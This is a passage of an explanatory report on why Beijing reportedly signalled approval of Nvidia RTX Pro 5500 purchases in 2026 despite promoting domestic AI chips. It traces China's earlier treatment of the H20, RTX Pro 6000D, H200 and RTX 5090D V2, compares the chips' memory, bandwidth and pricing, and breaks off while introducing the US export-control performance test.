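# Why Beijing signalled approval of Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 purchases while promoting domestic AI chips

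## What did China's industry ministry signal in September 2026, and how do we know?

The RTX Pro 5500 is a graphics card for professional workstations that the American chip company Nvidia unveiled in September 2026. Cards of this kind can also run AI models. Later that month, China's industry ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), reportedly told some Chinese technology companies that it intended to let them buy the card. Companies named in connection with the purchases include ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider.

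The signal is in tension with the Chinese government's policy of getting AI companies to buy from domestic designers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Gordon (2025) described this push for homegrown AI chips in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*. In September 2025, another Chinese regulator told companies to cancel their orders for a similar Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). US export controls also restricted Nvidia's sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that they cut its share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, as quoted in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The ministry responsible for China's chip industry was thus apparently ready to let the industry's largest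 foreign rival back into a market it had all but left. How far this departs from the government's policy depends on what the ministry committed to, and there is little public evidence of that.

### The chips and the agencies

An AI accelerator is a chip built or used to run the large parallel calculations of AI models. A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying grids of numbers together. Most of these multiplications can be done at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units does them much faster than an ordinary processor with a few dozen cores. Graphics chips originally had this design because drawing an image means doing much the same calculation for millions of pixels, so a card sold to engineers and film editors can also be used as an AI accelerator.

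Training sets a model's parameters. The chips run the model on a large body of data, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this many times. Training a large model usually takes many linked chips working for weeks or months. The links matter a great deal because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, with its parameters fixed. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a training run does, and different requests can go to different machines. The total can still be enormous when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, or when agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps) call the model repeatedly. The companies apparently plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to three people who spoke to Reuters and are cited in *Nvidia blames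 “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

China's industry ministry makes policy for manufacturing, electronics and telecommunications, so its remit covers the companies that design chips and many of those that need them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator with powers over online content and data security, issued the 2025 instruction against the RTX Pro 6000D. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, had no known role in the September 2026 signal.

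The change of agency between the two episodes might mean that Beijing now gives industrial supply more weight than security. It might equally reflect only which agency was assigned to talk to the companies that month.

### What the ministry reportedly told the companies

The Information, an American technology news site, published Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* on 27 September 2026. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Liu opened cautiously, writing that the government had signalled that it "could allow" some domestic companies to buy the card. Liu added that Chinese AI firms were short of computing power to run their chatbots and agents. That shortage may well explain the signal, but Liu did not present it as a reason the ministry had given.

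In a summary published the same day, *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500*, Stan (2026) wrote that the ministry had recently asked some firms how many of the cards they planned to buy and what they wanted them for. It had also told some of the companies that it intended to approve the purchases. This is firmer than "could allow" because it means the ministry had made a choice, though it could still change its mind.

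It is also unclear which companies had heard of the intended approval. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *中國傳考慮放行輝達新晶片採購 阿里巴巴.字節跳動被要求申報需求*, named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that had to declare their plans, but wrote only that "some companies" had heard of the approval. The second group may be smaller than the first, so Alibaba or ByteDance may have submitted its numbers and still been waiting for an answer.

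The story has also circulated with claims that ByteDance was interested in about 1 million cards and that orders had to be placed by 30 September. Neither detail appears in Stan's or 吳's account, so both deserve less weight than the core claim. A million cards would cost roughly $11.4 billion at the price of about $11,400 each that Reuters later reported. That quantity is at least plausible, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than three million cards by 20 October. If the deadline is also right, it fell three days after the story broke, and buyers probably had to commit on the basis of a signalled intention to approve purchases.

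### From a request to a delivered card

The evidence covers only the first two of the four separate steps from intending to approve the cards to having them in Chinese data centres. An intention to approve them also doesn't mean that they have been approved.

| Step | What it would settle | Evidence by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for plans | How many cards each firm wants, and for what use | Two anonymous people, through Liu |
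| Stated intention to approve | That some firms can expect permission | The same two people |
| Formal approval | Which firms may buy, how many cards, on what conditions | None known |
| Customs clearance | That cards may enter mainland China | None known |

吳 made the same distinction on 28 September. A company's declaration of demand does not mean that the chips have permission to enter China or that a deal is complete. Even if the purchases went ahead, the timing, the quantity allowed to each company and the criteria for review were unclear. No known public source has clarified these points since.

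Stan reported in October that Nvidia had told customers to expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Customs officials have therefore had little chance to clear or block the cards. Until the cards reach the border in quantity, nobody outside the government can observe whether officials let them through.

The H200, an older and more powerful Nvidia data-centre chip, shows why this caution matters. In January 2026 three people told Reuters that China had approved its first batch of H200 imports, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission for more than 400,000 in all. Yet by August, as Stan noted, ByteDance and Tencent had been told to keep the first shipments in Hong Kong, a separate customs territory where companies can own the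 chips without bringing them through mainland customs. The evidence for the RTX Pro 5500 is so far only a reported intention, which is weaker than the approval reported for the H200.

### How strong the evidence is

The claim about the ministry rests on one outlet, The Information, and two unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and Stan wrote in The Next Web that the site had not independently verified it either. Other coverage adds little support, because accounts such as Stan's and 吳's repeat The Information's report without sources of their own. The 2025 instruction against the RTX Pro 6000D had better support. Gordon cited a Financial Times story based on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, and Bloomberg attributed its own story to people familiar with it.

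The sources' anonymity alone should not count for much against the report. Bloomberg's sources in 2025 asked for anonymity because the decision was not public, and the January approval of the H200 also became known through unnamed people. Chinese agencies seem to give companies this kind of guidance in private. If so, the lack of a published notice is little evidence of whether Liu's sources were right. There is still room for doubt because nobody outside The Information knows who the two people are. Someone at a would-be buyer, or at one of Nvidia's partners, could have an interest in making approval look closer than it was.

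The best later support for Liu's account is indirect. On 20 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders with a combined sticker price of more than $35 billion. This is new reporting on a different fact, but it fits Liu's account well because large companies do not usually place orders that large for goods they expect their own government to block, especially when a regulator made them drop a similar card the year before.

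The orders do not show that the ministry approved anything. Chinese firms have ordered an Nvidia card before without secure permission to receive it. When the CAC intervened against the RTX Pro 6000D, its instructions included cancelling existing orders. The October orders may also have committed buyers to less than the headline sum suggests, because Nvidia had told customers it could not guarantee to fill them. A company that thinks approval is likely and supply is scarce has good reason to order early and settle the permission later.

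By November, press attention had shifted from permission to supply. Chinese AI laboratories expected to receive only about 1 per cent of what they had ordered, according to Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026). The shift is at best weak evidence that buyers regarded Beijing's consent as settled, because it reflects what journalists chose to write about.

On this evidence, the ministry probably asked for plans and gave some firms an encouraging answer. Outsiders can only guess whether a formal approval followed, because a quiet approval in October would look much the same from abroad as no approval.

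### What officials and Nvidia have said

Stan reported that neither the ministry nor Nvidia, Alibaba or ByteDance had commented publicly by the Sunday the story appeared. No public statement by the ministry confirming the signal or giving a reason for it is known, though the foreign press could have missed a remark at one of its briefings or the commerce ministry's.

The nearest thing to an official comment came from another ministry and concerned another chip. *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that on 12 November a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite US export controls. Mao said, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," but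 added that China's position on US chip exports was consistent and that it opposed Washington's "overstretching" of national security and its suppression of Chinese institutions. This answer concerns what the United States will sell and doesn't establish what China will let its companies buy, since a government can resent being refused a chip and still prefer that its firms buy a domestic one.

Nvidia's public statements do not settle the matter either. By 20 October the company was blaming "outdated" curbs, according to the headline of Stan's story on the orders, presumably meaning the American export rules it has complained about before. A company in Nvidia's position has little to gain from publicly describing what a Chinese ministry tells its customers in private, so its failure to confirm the September report is weak evidence either way.

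Journalists and analysts therefore have to infer the motive. When the H200 approvals became known in January, TRT World, carrying Reuters' reporting, wrote that Beijing was trying to balance its need for AI against the development of its own industry. That explanation may apply equally to the RTX Pro 5500, but it was a reporter's interpretation of a decision about a different chip, about eight months before Nvidia unveiled this one.

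## How had Beijing treated earlier Nvidia chips?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, Chinese agencies intervened against at least four Nvidia products: the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D, the H200 and the RTX 5090D V2 gaming card. These cases are the best available guide to whether approving the RTX Pro 5500 would break with past practice. They are hard to reconstruct because officials put so little in writing. There is an official text for the H20 summons, but nearly everything after it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, Reuters, Bloomberg or The Information, and their accounts sometimes disagree.

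### The H20 and the question of backdoors

The H20 was a data-centre chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. It earned the company $4.6 billion in China in one quarter, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Washington stopped the sales in April 2025 out of concern that China's military would use the chip. It allowed them again in July, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

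On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden functions that could let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, which rested on claims that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. The notice did not describe any flaw found in an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

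The worry had some basis, since a bill in Congress would have required location verification in controlled chips and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed exploring the same idea. But a summons is a mild measure, which Chinese law does not usually treat as a penalty, as Geopolitechs pointed out. The CAC had gone much further against Micron, an American memory-chip maker. In 2023 it opened a formal cybersecurity review and failed the company within eight weeks, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products. The CAC is not known to have made a comparable ruling against Nvidia.

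In August, Chinese authorities shifted their pressure from Nvidia to its customers. They sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Regulators also called in companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain why they were buying the chip.

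The Financial Times traced the campaign to a television interview in which Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that Washington wanted to sell China only its fourth-best chip and get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to the summary in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, Chinese officials found this insulting, and the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry stepped up their efforts to promote domestic chips. The CAC told large technology firms to place no new H20 orders until the government had finished a national security review. The NDRC asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

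The ministry that reportedly encouraged buyers of the RTX Pro 5500 in 2026 had helped discourage Nvidia purchases a year earlier. A change of agency is therefore less likely to explain why Beijing's response changed. The ministry seems to have either changed its position or treated the two products differently.

It is unclear how much security concerns drove the H20 campaign. Beijing was especially strict about government use, which suggests that security played some part, because a policy meant only to win customers for Huawei would have little reason to single out sensitive uses. But state bodies are also the customers that Beijing can most easily order to buy Chinese chips. Lutnick's remarks probably gave officials a reason to act on dependence as well as on backdoors. The two concerns overlap, because a country that relies on one foreign supplier for its AI chips is vulnerable whether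 or not the chips contain a backdoor.

Nvidia asked its suppliers to halt H20-related production by the end of August, The Information reported, according to Engadget. Gordon noted that Nvidia had no H20 sales to China in the quarter it had just reported. Beijing was only partly responsible for the lack of deliveries. Reuters reported in mid-September that shipments had not restarted partly because Nvidia still had to sort out its revenue-sharing deal with Washington.

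### The order against the RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia had introduced the RTX Pro 6000D in July 2025 as a second product for the Chinese market. It belonged to the Blackwell generation, newer than the H20's Hopper, but used conventional graphics memory. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the US limit of 1,400, compared with about 4,000 for the H20. Nvidia designed the card mainly for inference and charged around 50,000 yuan ($7,000), according to the Reuters report in CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025).

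The RTX Pro 6000D began shipping in the week of 15 September. That Monday, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). The case concerned conditions that China had attached to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. By Wednesday, the press had reported the CAC's instruction to stop testing the card and cancel existing orders. The instruction went further than the guidance on the H20, which had mostly discouraged new purchases.

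The order's scope is slightly uncertain. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) records in a correction that the Financial Times first reported that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word. In October, however, the Financial Times wrote that regulators had told firms to end orders and testing "for all Nvidia products". The narrower account is safer because Bloomberg's own sources also described an order about the RTX Pro 6000D. The difference may have been small in practice, since the NDRC had already asked firms to avoid Nvidia altogether.

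The CAC gave no public reason. Asked about the reports, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said only that China opposed discriminatory practices against particular countries and was willing to maintain dialogue to keep supply chains stable, according to Deccan Herald (2025). The reported private reason was that Chinese chips matched or beat the ones Nvidia could sell in China. Regulators reached that conclusion after calling in Chinese chip designers, including Huawei and Baidu, to report on how their products compared with Nvidia's.

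That claim was modest, because US rules had already limited the performance of the Nvidia products in the comparison. It also drew on reports from companies that stood to gain from a ban. According to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports*, engineers at Chinese technology firms still said in October that Nvidia's chips performed better, although they may have meant Nvidia's full range. The comparison also didn't show that Chinese factories could make enough chips to replace those the firms would lose under a ban.

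The firms' losses would depend on how many cards they wanted. The Financial Times reported that several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands and had begun verification work with Nvidia's server suppliers. Bloomberg gave the same figure. A day before the order became public, Reuters had reported only lukewarm demand. Two people familiar with procurement talks told Reuters that the card was expensive for what it did. In tests it was slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the United States bars from China but that grey-market dealers sold for less than half the price. Stan reports that Reuters' sources said much the same in October 2026 and added that buyers had been holding out for something more powerful.

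These accounts are compatible. Tens of thousands of cards is a small purchase for companies of this size, and analysts had expected far more. JPMorgan forecast production of about 1.5 million in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley predicted 2 million in the pipeline. Fifty thousand cards would have cost about $350 million, or 1 per cent of the later $35 billion in orders for the RTX Pro 5500. Some buyers may also have played down their interest because they sensed official disapproval. Either way, Beijing's order against the RTX Pro 6000D did little harm to China's AI companies, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing acts when they badly want a card.

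### From instructions to customs checks

Until the autumn of 2025, Chinese customs had done little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the duties. Teams of officers then began checking semiconductor shipments at major ports, in coordination with the CAC. They looked first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure that firms had stopped ordering them. They later widened the search to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled products that broke US export rules. Some officers also checked whether companies had made false declarations in the past. Three people described the checks to the Financial Times, which had earlier found that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia's best AI chips into China in three months.

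Customs checks let the agencies enforce informal guidance without publishing a rule. Companies that risked ignoring a discouraging notice still could not use chips that officers had stopped at the port. The checks also put pressure on the grey market, which had been supplying stronger chips than Nvidia could legally sell in China.

In November Beijing reportedly went further and banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists this ban alongside the actions against the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D, the H200 and the RTX 5090D V2, and uses the word "reportedly" for all of them.

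### The H200: permission without deliveries

The H200 was a harder case for Beijing because Chinese chips had yet to match some of its capabilities, especially for training, so officials could not easily claim that domestic products were good enough. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. Reuters reported that month that Chinese officials had held emergency meetings about the offer and that Beijing had not yet approved any purchase. In January Washington formally moved to reviewing export applications one by one.

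Beijing first responded to orders for Nvidia's H200 by asking some technology companies to pause them in early January, and a requirement to buy domestic chips seemed likely to follow, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). The following week, customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country. On 13 January, officials summoned companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Buying chips for research with universities was one example of a necessary purchase, according to HotHardware (2026).

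Customs gave no reason and did not say whether the measure was temporary, according to Zakomoldina's summary of the Reuters report. Two weeks later Beijing softened its position and approved the first 400,000 or so H200s, while other companies joined a queue, TRT World reported. Chinese firms had by then ordered more than two million H200s, according to Reuters, so the approval covered at most about a fifth of the orders.

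The approvals also came with conditions that officials were still working out. One source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not turning them into orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported one possible condition, a fixed ratio "between the American chip giant's products and domestic chips". The wording suggests 70 per cent Nvidia and 30 per cent Chinese, which would require a company buying 70,000 H200s to buy 30,000 domestic chips as well. If the ratio ran the other way, the same company would need more than 160,000 domestic chips. MLex appears to be the only outlet to report a ratio, and it is unclear whether Beijing ever enforced one.

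China had imported no H200 chips by May, according to Asia Times. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the decision was ultimately Beijing's, and Trump complained that China was blocking purchases that Washington had licensed. The customs instruction in January and the terms of the later approvals support this account, though American officials had an interest in blaming Beijing.

### A gaming card joins the list

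The fourth product, the RTX 5090D V2, was much closer in design to the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia had released this Blackwell gaming card for the Chinese market in August 2025. Its nominal customers were gamers and animators. But Chinese AI developers who could not get better chips had been installing it in servers for training and inference, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*.

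Chinese customs stopped the imports on 15 May 2026, the day Trump's delegation left Beijing after a summit with Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang was in the delegation, and investors had hoped he would return with approval for the H200. Customs published no notice, so the reason for the ban is unknown. Protecting Chinese gaming cards from competition is an unlikely reason, because the RTX 5080, a weaker Nvidia card that remained on sale, was still several times faster than the best Chinese graphics card, according to Asia Times. The ban was more likely meant to close what a Chinese columnist quoted by the newspaper called a "back channel" to Blackwell computing power.

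The ban on the RTX 5090D V2 makes the later signal on the RTX Pro 5500 more surprising than the order against the RTX Pro 6000D does. The ban came only four months before the signal, when AI developers were actively using the RTX 5090D V2. The order was a year old by then and concerned a card that few companies badly wanted.

### Summer 2026: small quantities for training

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong, and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited quantities for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips,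 and Beijing wanted firms to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. These details appear in a Reuters account carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

This is the clearest rule in this history, although it comes from a single outlet's report. It reserved the larger and faster-growing type of work for domestic chips and allowed Nvidia chips where domestic ones were weakest. It also cut the ceiling to less than half of the 400,000 approved in January.

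The first H200 deliveries with publicly reported quantities came in August. The Financial Times, citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland in recent weeks, and that a few other companies could soon get similar amounts. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Chinese regulators wanted most of these chips to stay in Hong Kong to support domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The NDRC decided on purchases case by case, and Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A company could therefore own tens of thousands of H200s that it could not use on the mainland or in Hong Kong.

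The figures for buyers and allowances are confusing because they measure permissions from two governments at different times:

| Figure | Who set it | When it became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 400,000 chips for three companies | Beijing | January 2026 |
| About 10 licensed buyers | Washington | May 2026 |
| Fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training | Beijing | July 2026 |
| Up to 100,000 chips for each company | Washington | August 2026 |

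At 100,000 chips each, the US limit would allow ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent 300,000 in total, fewer than Beijing had approved for the three in January. Either Beijing approved more in January than Washington later licensed, or the 100,000 limit did not apply equally to every buyer. The number of buyers is clearer. Reuters counted 10 in May, and Quaggin wrote "around 10" in July. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described exports expanding that month to a broader group of licensed buyers, which may mean that the number had passed 10 or that Li was comparing it with an earlier, shorter list. With 10 buyers, the US ceiling would be about a million chips, at least five times the total that Beijing reportedly had in mind, so Beijing's limit was clearly the one that mattered.

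### The Hong Kong stockpile and the end of shipments

By early November, Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Buyers still wanted the chips. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reported.

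On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products, including the H200, to China. She said sales of these products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that the company had no current plans for more. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). So many chips were already stuck in Hong Kong that sending more would have made little commercial sense, which may be enough to explain the halt. Washington may also have changed its policy, but Kress did not mention a change.

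Sales of $2.4 billion seem low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. The weaker H20 sold for $10,000 to $12,000, and even at $10,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 240,000 H200s. Kessler's testimony makes large sales before mid-July unlikely. So Nvidia or its partners probably still owned much of the stockpile, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The first explanation fits an August report by Tom's Hardware that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers. If that explanation is right, Beijing's restrictions had left Nvidia, rather than the Chinese buyers, with much of the cost of the unused chips.

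### Which chips got in

| Product | Kind of chip | What Beijing let in | What Beijing held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Weakened data-centre chip | Little or nothing known after July 2025 | New orders, most firmly for government work |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Workstation card for inference | A few days of shipments at most | Testing and all orders |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Gaming card also used for AI | Imports until mid-May 2026 | All imports after that |
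| RTX 5080 | Weaker gaming card | Still on sale in May 2026 | Nothing known |
| H200 | Stronger data-centre chip, wanted for training | About 10,000 each for several large companies | Bulk imports, with about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong |

The H200 is the strongest product in the table and the only AI data-centre chip that Chinese officials are known to have let in after the summer of 2025. They were stricter with the weaker H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, where they believed Chinese designers had caught up. Officials most likely admitted Nvidia chips when they thought no Chinese chip could do the same job.

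Beijing also limited purchases by use and quantity. The July guidance favoured training, and the January exception for necessary purchases reportedly covered university research. Government work and state-funded data centres faced the tightest limits. Even for permitted uses, the known deliveries came in lots of about 10,000 chips per company, a tenth of what Washington allowed. The evidence for this pattern comes largely from the H200, and officials could have kept the lots small for unreported reasons, such as testing the chips for security before admitting more.

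Given how Beijing had treated earlier Nvidia chips, a company planning its purchases in August 2026 should have expected it to refuse the RTX Pro 5500. Like the RTX Pro 6000D, the 5500 is a workstation card that buyers would use mainly for inference. Officials had reserved inference for domestic chips only two months before the ministry signalled approval. Buyers then ordered more than three million cards, at least fifteen times the number of H200s Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve.

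## What can the RTX Pro 5500 do, and do US rules allow its sale to China?

The RTX Pro 5500 is close to a gaming card with much more memory. It uses the same Blackwell chip, the GB202, as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Both cards use 170 of the chip's 192 processing blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. That gives each card 21,760 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for the chip's small arithmetic units. The RTX 5090 has 32GB of memory and the RTX Pro 5500 has 84GB. Nvidia's product page lists the RTX Pro 5500's memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and its maximum power draw as 600 watts, as Lilly reported in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (2026).

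The card connects to a server through PCIe 5.0, the standard slot for graphics cards, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). Owners can split it into two isolated 42GB halves, so two customers of a cloud company could share one card.

The table below compares the RTX Pro 5500 with the RTX Pro 6000D, the H200 and the Ascend 950PR, an AI accelerator that Huawei released in 2026. Huawei's figures come from its September 2025 announcement, and the chips it ships may differ. The H200 price is one eighth of the unofficial price of an eight-chip server in October 2026, so it includes a share of the cost of the server's other parts.

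| | RTX Pro 5500 | RTX Pro 6000D | H200 | Ascend 950PR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 84GB GDDR7 | 84GB GDDR7 | 141GB HBM | 128GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
| Link between cards, both directions | About 128 GB/s | About 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 600 to 900 trillion (estimate) | No confirmed figure | 1,979 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
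| Reported price in China | About $11,400 | About $7,000 in 2025 | More than $100,000 | About the same as the RTX Pro 5500 |

Huawei's Ascend 950PR costs about the same as the RTX Pro 5500 but has better specifications, with 50% more memory, slightly more bandwidth and a link about 15 times as fast. If Beijing allows Nvidia chips only when no Chinese chip can do the same job, as its treatment of the H200 suggested, these specifications give it no reason to allow the RTX Pro 5500. Yet Chinese companies ordered more than three million of the cards, probably in part because Huawei cannot make enough chips and in part because of software.

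CUDA is the software that programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips, and much of the world's AI code depends on it. Huawei's Ascend chips need a different system, CANN. A company that runs its models on Nvidia hardware can usually move them to another Nvidia card with modest changes. Code tuned for the H200 still needs some adapting, because the GB202 lacks some of the instructions found in data-centre chips. Moving to Ascend generally takes more rewriting and testing, which takes engineers away from other projects.

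### Memory, bandwidth and links

A card's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140GB at 16 bits per parameter, 70GB at 8 bits and 35GB at 4 bits. One RTX Pro 5500 can hold the 8-bit version with 14GB to spare. An RTX 5090 cannot hold even the 4-bit version. Engineers can divide a model among several cards, but the cards must then exchange results for every piece of text. Some memory must also stay free for the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results from the conversation so far and grows as the conversation gets longer.

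Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text with a language model. The model produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter that the model uses from memory. When the chip serves a single request, reading the parameters takes much longer than doing the arithmetic on them, so the top speed is the bandwidth divided by the amount of data read per token. For the 70GB model, that is about 20 tokens per second on an RTX Pro 5500 and 69 on an H200.

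The difference comes from the type of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses stacked chips beside the processor, with thousands of very short connections. GDDR7, the graphics memory on the RTX Pro 5500, uses separate chips soldered onto the circuit board around the processor. Each GDDR7 connection carries about four times as much data per second as an HBM connection on the H200, but the H200 has about fourteen times as many. GDDR7 is cheaper because it doesn't need stacking or specialised packaging.

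Slow links matter most in training. Each card calculates its own corrections to the model's parameters, and the cards must combine them before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the corrections take up 20GB at 16 bits each. If eight cards combine these corrections by a common method, each card sends 35GB per step. This takes at least half a second over PCIe 5.0, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, and less than a tenth of a second over the H200's link. Software can hide some of the delay by sending early results while the chip is still computing. But large runs use thousands of chips and repeat this exchange over many thousands of steps, and the largest models also need exchanges within each step.

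The RTX Pro 5500 is therefore a poor choice for training a large model from scratch. It could still train small models or fine-tune existing ones. Chinese developers had already used gaming cards with the same kind of link for training.

### A trillion-parameter model on eight cards

Buyers reportedly plan to put eight of the cards in each server, for a total of 672GB of memory. That is enough to hold a model with one trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open Chinese models, at 4 bits per parameter. The parameters take up 500GB, and the scaling factors that 4-bit formats also store bring the total to about 560GB, assuming one 8-bit factor for every 16 parameters.

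The calculations below use the simpler figure of 500GB. They assume that the server handles one request at a time, that every card reaches its full advertised bandwidth, and that reading the key-value cache and exchanging data between cards take no time. Real speeds will therefore be lower.

| | Eight RTX Pro 5500s | Eight H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total memory | 672GB | 1,128GB |
| Memory left after loading the model | 172GB | 628GB |
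| Total bandwidth | 11,184 GB/s | 38,400 GB/s |
| Maximum speed if each token uses all parameters | 22 tokens per second | 77 tokens per second |
| Maximum speed if each token uses 32 billion | About 700 tokens per second | 2,400 tokens per second |

The last row is closer to how current models work. Most very large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, that means reading about 16GB of weights per token instead of 500GB.

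At such speeds, the links between cards noticeably slow even inference. Suppose the model has 60 layers, the cards exchange results twice per layer, and each exchange takes 20 microseconds. The exchanges add 2.4 milliseconds to each token, more than the 1.4 milliseconds needed to read the parameters. The maximum speed falls from about 700 tokens per second to about 260. That is still far faster than anyone reads, but an agent that writes long chains of reasoning before it acts would benefit from more speed.

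A commercial service handles many requests together, so reading the parameters once produces a token for each of several users. This raises a server's total output well above the figures in the table, until the server runs out of computing power or memory for the conversations. The RTX Pro 5500 is also weaker at handling many requests together. If a long conversation takes up 7GB of cache, eight RTX Pro 5500s have room for 24 such conversations and eight H200s have room for 89.

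The H200 server is 3.4 times as fast by the bandwidth measure, but its unofficial price was more than $800,000 in October, while eight RTX Pro 5500s cost about $91,000. Even if the rest of the server doubled that cost, the RTX system would produce more text per dollar. Scarcity inflates the H200's price in China, so this advantage would shrink if Beijing let H200s in freely.

### How Washington scores a chip

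The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, set out the main test in October 2023. It measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines in this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

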